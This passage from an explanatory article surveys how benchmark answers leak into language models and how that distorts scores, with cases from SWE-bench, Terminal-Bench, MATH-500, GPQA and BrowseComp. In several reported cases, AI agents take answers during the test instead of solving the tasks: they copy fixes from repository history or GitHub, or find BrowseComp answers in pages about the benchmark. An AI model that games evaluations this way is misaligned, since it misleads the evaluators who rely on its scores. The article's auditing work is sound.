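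A search for overlapping text can only show that an answer was in the training data, but an influence study can suggest that the model made little use of it. Zhang, Dev and colleagues' later study of OLMo 2 suggested this for questions rewritten from papers.

The estimates are approximate, however, and researchers can check only a sample of the documents. Ruis and colleagues studied only two models and searched a small part of the training data, so they may have missed an important document. The method also needs access to the weights and the training data, so independent researchers cannot use it on the leading commercial models.

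### Switching between copying and recall

Other researchers intervene in a model while it is answering. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) studies what happens when the prompt contradicts a fact the model has stored. For example, Elkhorn Ridge is in Antarctica, but the prompt might place it in the Americas.

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The researchers recorded these states for thousands of questions under two conditions. In one, the sentence in the prompt gave a false answer to the question. In the other, it mentioned the same false answer in an unrelated context, such as gardening. Subtracting the average state in the first condition from the average in the second gave a direction, *v*. They then changed the model's states while it answered new questions:

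new state = old state + *αv*.

A positive *α* pushes the model towards recalling the stored fact, and a negative one towards copying from the prompt.

Without the intervention, the models almost always copied the false answer when the prompt stated it with authority. With *α* = 30 at the best layer, Gemma 2 2B gave the stored answer to 66% of the questions in one dataset, and the smaller OLMo 2 1B did so for 25%. The researchers also tried to make the models copy the false answer, using vague prompts that the models normally ignored. With *α* = −3, Gemma copied it up to 34% of the time and OLMo 15%.

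Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall. They mean that inducing copying took a much smaller push and worked at more places in the prompt, although its success rates were lower. Inducing recall worked only at the words that named the false answer, and it made the models' output less fluent.

These results show that a model can follow a false document while the correct fact is still stored in its weights. The answer alone shows which source the model used, but not whether it could have used the other. The experiments covered only three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and only questions for which the models could produce both answers. The questions asked for single facts, so the results don't show whether a similar switch exists between recalling a solution and working one out.

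A model can also store a fact but fail to produce it when asked. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught small models the capitals of invented countries. One model first trained on one set of capitals in five formats, such as questions and short labels, while another saw the same set only as plain statements. Both then learned the same new capitals from plain statements.

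Both models could complete "The capital of X is" almost perfectly. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", the model with varied practice gave the right answer 97.7% of the time and the model without it 0.0%. Training that model four times as long on the new facts didn't help. But its accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3% when the researchers replaced its hidden state just before the answer with the state from a prompt that worked, so it had already learned the facts.

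A tester who asks for a hidden word or option in an unfamiliar format may therefore miss something the model has memorized. The result also supports the idea that the leaked copies of GSM8K didn't help Olmo 3 because their format differed from the test's. Jang and colleagues worked with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and practice with a few formats removed most of the problem. Large commercial models have seen facts and questions in many formats, so they probably have this problem less often.

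## Documented cases of leaked answers

Indirect signs of memorization usually leave room for doubt. The cases below have more direct evidence: a model wrote out parts of a test, investigators found the questions in the training data, or logs recorded the model looking up the answers. It is often still unclear how much the leak raised the score.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while the second already passes and should still pass afterwards. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

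SWE-bench takes its tasks from public projects, so a model trained on code from GitHub may have seen the original fixes. OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and in August 2024 released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which soon became a standard measure of progress. OpenAI stopped reporting its scores in February 2026, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress.

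OpenAI chose 138 coding tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). The most common flaw was tests that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct solution with a different function name fails. Other tests check for features that the description leaves out.

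The 59.4% covers only tasks OpenAI picked because its model had trouble with them, so it doesn't apply to all 500. But 82 tasks are still 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them without knowing the hidden requirements, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, not far above the leading score at the time.

A model that has memorized the original fix can meet requirements that the task description doesn't spell out. In a task from Django, a framework for building websites, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI gives this as an example from 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved although they seemed almost impossible.

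The leak helped models as much as it did because the grading was faulty. The test required `edit_only`, but the description didn't ask for it, so remembering it gave a model a much larger advantage than it otherwise would have. If no model had known about `edit_only`, the flawed test would have lowered every model's score. OpenAI links GPT-5.2's knowledge of it to Django's release notes, so deleting every copy of the benchmark from the training data might not have prevented the problem.

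OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, to see what they could recall. All three reproduced an original fix or specific wording from a task description. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much.

The published examples vary in how strongly they suggest a leak. Given only a task's ID, Gemini produced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers, which is very hard to explain unless it had seen the task before. GPT-5.2 wrote the exact two lines of another fix, but it had already been told in the prompt that the program shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and the fix is a simple check for a missing username or password. Claude quoted a comment in the code word for word, but the original fix deleted that comment, so Claude could have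 learned it from any older copy of the project. A model taking the test would also see the comment.

These examples prove that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much it raised their scores. To test for an advantage, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, paired 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with other bug fixes from the same projects. They asked two models which files needed changing, without showing them any code. GPT-4.1 named a correct file among its three guesses for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the others. The gap of 10 points has a 95% confidence interval of −3 to 23 points, so it could be due to chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a gap of 7 points, which was also inconclusive.

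The comparison fixes are public too. If a model has memorized a project's whole history, it will do equally well on both sets, and this design will not detect the memorization.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks that often require changes to several files. When OpenAI questioned models about these tasks in the same way, it found fewer and weaker signs of exposure, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

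OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it, on July 8, 2026 (the date is from The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, 2026). The top score had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 tasks. A first filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

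The leading model's score of 80.3% is suspicious. About 25% of all tasks have flaws that should make a correct solution fail. This excludes the 9.4% for which the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests were too lenient, which makes a task easier to pass. A model that failed all of the 25% would score at most about 75%, so the leading model must have passed some of them. It may have guessed the hidden requirements from the surrounding code, remembered them or found them during the test.

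Some models found the answers during the test, because each worked in a copy of the project that still contained its later history, including the fix. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing this history lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.45% to 50.58%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each lost between 3 and 4 points, while other models' scores hardly changed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because of such copying, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Searching a model's training data would not have revealed this leak, because the answers were in the test environment.

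In October 2026, Dan, Da and colleagues released a repaired version of the benchmark, described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026). They removed 89 tasks, leaving 642, and repaired 391. When they changed a task's instructions, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the fix had to solve it from the new text alone. They also blocked models' internet access during the tasks. Before this change, one leading model had copied fixes from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks, or about two-thirds, though some of the failures may be ordinary variation between runs.

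On the new version, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solves 87.2%. Scores vary more on a subset of 51 hard tasks, from 52.9% to 98.0%. Remembering unstated details should help less after the repairs, because the instructions now state more of them. But blocking the internet can't remove a fix that a model memorized in training. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites footnotes in the developers' announcements of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 that mention evidence of memorization on SWE-bench Pro.

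### Models that know the hidden tests

A model's output can also reveal grading criteria that were missing from its instructions. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives AI agents practical tasks on a computer and checks the results with hidden tests. In one task, the agent has to harmonize a melody for four voices in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions don't limit how high or low each voice may go, but the hidden tests do. When researchers asked the model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, the list included the hidden tests' limits for all four voices.

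That example is not conclusive, since harmony textbooks give standard ranges for each voice. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares the model with its predecessor, which is more informative. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so on 6. While solving tasks, K3.1 Pro stated them on 9 of 63 and K3 on 1. A language model judged the responses, so individual cases may be wrong, but random errors are unlikely to produce such a large difference.

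The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules. The model kept following the old rule. A model relying only on general expertise should have followed the new instruction, so this is better evidence that the model had learned the test.

### Base models that recite test sets

The same paper reports even clearer evidence in base models, which have had no post-training. Testers usually give such a model a few solved examples and then a question. If they let it keep writing after its answer, it normally makes up more questions in the same format. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base instead wrote out the next questions in the benchmark, in order and with their answers. On HumanEval, it reproduced a misspelling, "examble", from the original file.

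The researchers tested four base models on 20 benchmarks. They counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced its full text, any answer options and the reference answer, none of which were in the prompt. They then recalculated each model's average score with all leaked questions marked wrong.

| Model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
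| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |

A model that writes out a long question and its exact answer has very likely trained on them. WinoGrande is an exception. It consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word, so a model given one can often write the other, and all four models "leaked" 13 to 14% of it. The results don't show that anyone added the questions to the training data on purpose, because copies of these benchmarks are common on the web.

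The last column is a lower limit on what the models would score without the leak. ERNIE's HumanEval score drops from 100% to 3.7% under this rule, although it could probably solve many of these short exercises without having seen them. The researchers emphasize that ERNIE falls from first place to last, but its true rank could be anywhere in between.

### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

In 2025, a leak changed how researchers interpreted a surprising result about reinforcement learning. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that rewarding answers at random raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, by about 21 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Rewarding only correct answers raised the score by about 29 points, so most of the improvement seemed not to depend on information about which answers were right. Other model families gained little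 or nothing from random rewards.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5 had seen the MATH-500 test during training. They gave the model the first 60% of each question and asked it to continue. It completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen2.5 completed none of the problems in a set published after its release. If it were just good at guessing how mathematics problems end, it should have completed some of the new ones too.

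The researchers then generated long arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards had apparently helped the model recall answers it had memorized, without teaching it mathematics.

The new problems differ from the old ones in type as well as age. Shao and colleagues instead attributed the gain to random rewards strengthening Qwen's existing habit of reasoning in computer code. That habit may help less with plain arithmetic than with the varied problems in MATH-500. The completed questions are strong evidence of a leak, but the arithmetic experiment alone can't show that the leak caused the whole 21-point gain.

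None of the four base models in the table above wrote out a complete MATH-500 question with its answer. They may still have memorized some, because this method only detects questions that a model happens to recite without being given the beginning.

### Reworded science questions in Soofi S

In July 2026, a German consortium released Soofi S, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, and published its training data. People outside the project soon found reworded questions from the science benchmark GPQA in the data, in English and in machine-translated German. The developers confirmed this in a revised technical report, which The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) summarizes.

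The leak was an accident. The developers had meant to include reworded questions from the training sets of 25 benchmarks, to familiarize the model with common formats. But GPQA has no training set, and the website that hosts it labels all its test questions "train" by default. The developers' program selected questions by that label, so it included GPQA's test questions. The same mistake added questions from three other benchmarks, none of which the developers had used to evaluate the model.

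Anyone can inspect the data, so the exposure is not in doubt, but its effect on the score is much less certain. During the second stage of training, Soofi S's score on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the benchmark, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. Its HumanEval score rose by 18.3 points over the same period, so the GPQA results did not look unusual. To measure how much of the 11-point rise came from the leak, the developers would have to train a second copy of the model without the leaked questions. Soofi S's 9.6-point lead on GPQA Diamond over an Nvidia model with the same architecture is no longer good evidence that it is better at science.

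When the developers removed GPQA from the results of all 16 models they compared, the ranking stayed the same. Ellamind, a company in the consortium, also confirmed the model's general performance using questions that Ellamind had kept private. This is reassuring, though an outside company would have been more independent.

To prevent another leak, the developers now address its cause by checking each benchmark's original publication to see which questions are meant for training. They also search the data for runs of words shared with test questions. This search would probably have missed many of the GPQA questions because they were reworded or translated, and Spiesberger and colleagues found that such filters catch few semantic duplicates.

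Outsiders could find this mistake only because the data was public. If a company made the same mistake with private data, its model's scores would look just as normal.

### Answers found during the test

A model that can search the web may find the answers to a test while taking it. This is a particular problem for BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find online. Testers can't block the internet, as they can for SWE-bench Pro, because BrowseComp measures how well a model searches.

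In March 2026, Anthropic described how Claude Opus 4.6 had found some BrowseComp answers in material about the benchmark instead of researching the questions. In a few cases, the model had identified the test. Anthropic then improved its checks and corrected the score in the model's system card, a document about its abilities and safety. The new checks flagged 11 answers from runs in which several copies of the model worked together. Anthropic blocked the pages containing leaked answers and asked those 11 questions again. The model still got 8 right, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

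Claude Sonnet 4.6 seems to have depended more on the leaks. Anthropic again flagged 11 answers, but the model got only 5 of those questions right on the second attempt, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. With so few questions, the difference between the two models could be due to chance. The leaks had little effect on either model's total score because they involved less than 1% of the questions. These figures include only the leaks Anthropic detected, and its original checks had missed some.

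A model that retrieved a leaked answer may not have needed it. Asking the questions again without the leaked pages shows whether it did.

New questions offer little protection when a model can search the web, because it can find answers posted after its training cutoff. Yang and colleagues tried 40 searches for 20 SWE-bench Verified tasks. In 35 of the searches, a page about the task appeared among the top ten results. Seven searches led directly to the original fix and another 23 to part of it.

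One paper recommends treating exposure in training, retrieval during the test and leaks in the testing software as separate problems, since each requires different evidence. For example, a tester needs the model's search logs to detect retrieval, while software leaks show up in the prompts and the grading program. The paper examined nine test setups on a public leaderboard and confirmed software leaks in four. It confirmed no retrieval, but for most of the setups it lacked the evidence to rule it out.

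Blocking known pages helps only until someone posts another copy of the answers. Testers who allow web access therefore have to keep updating the list of blocked pages and read the logs after each run.
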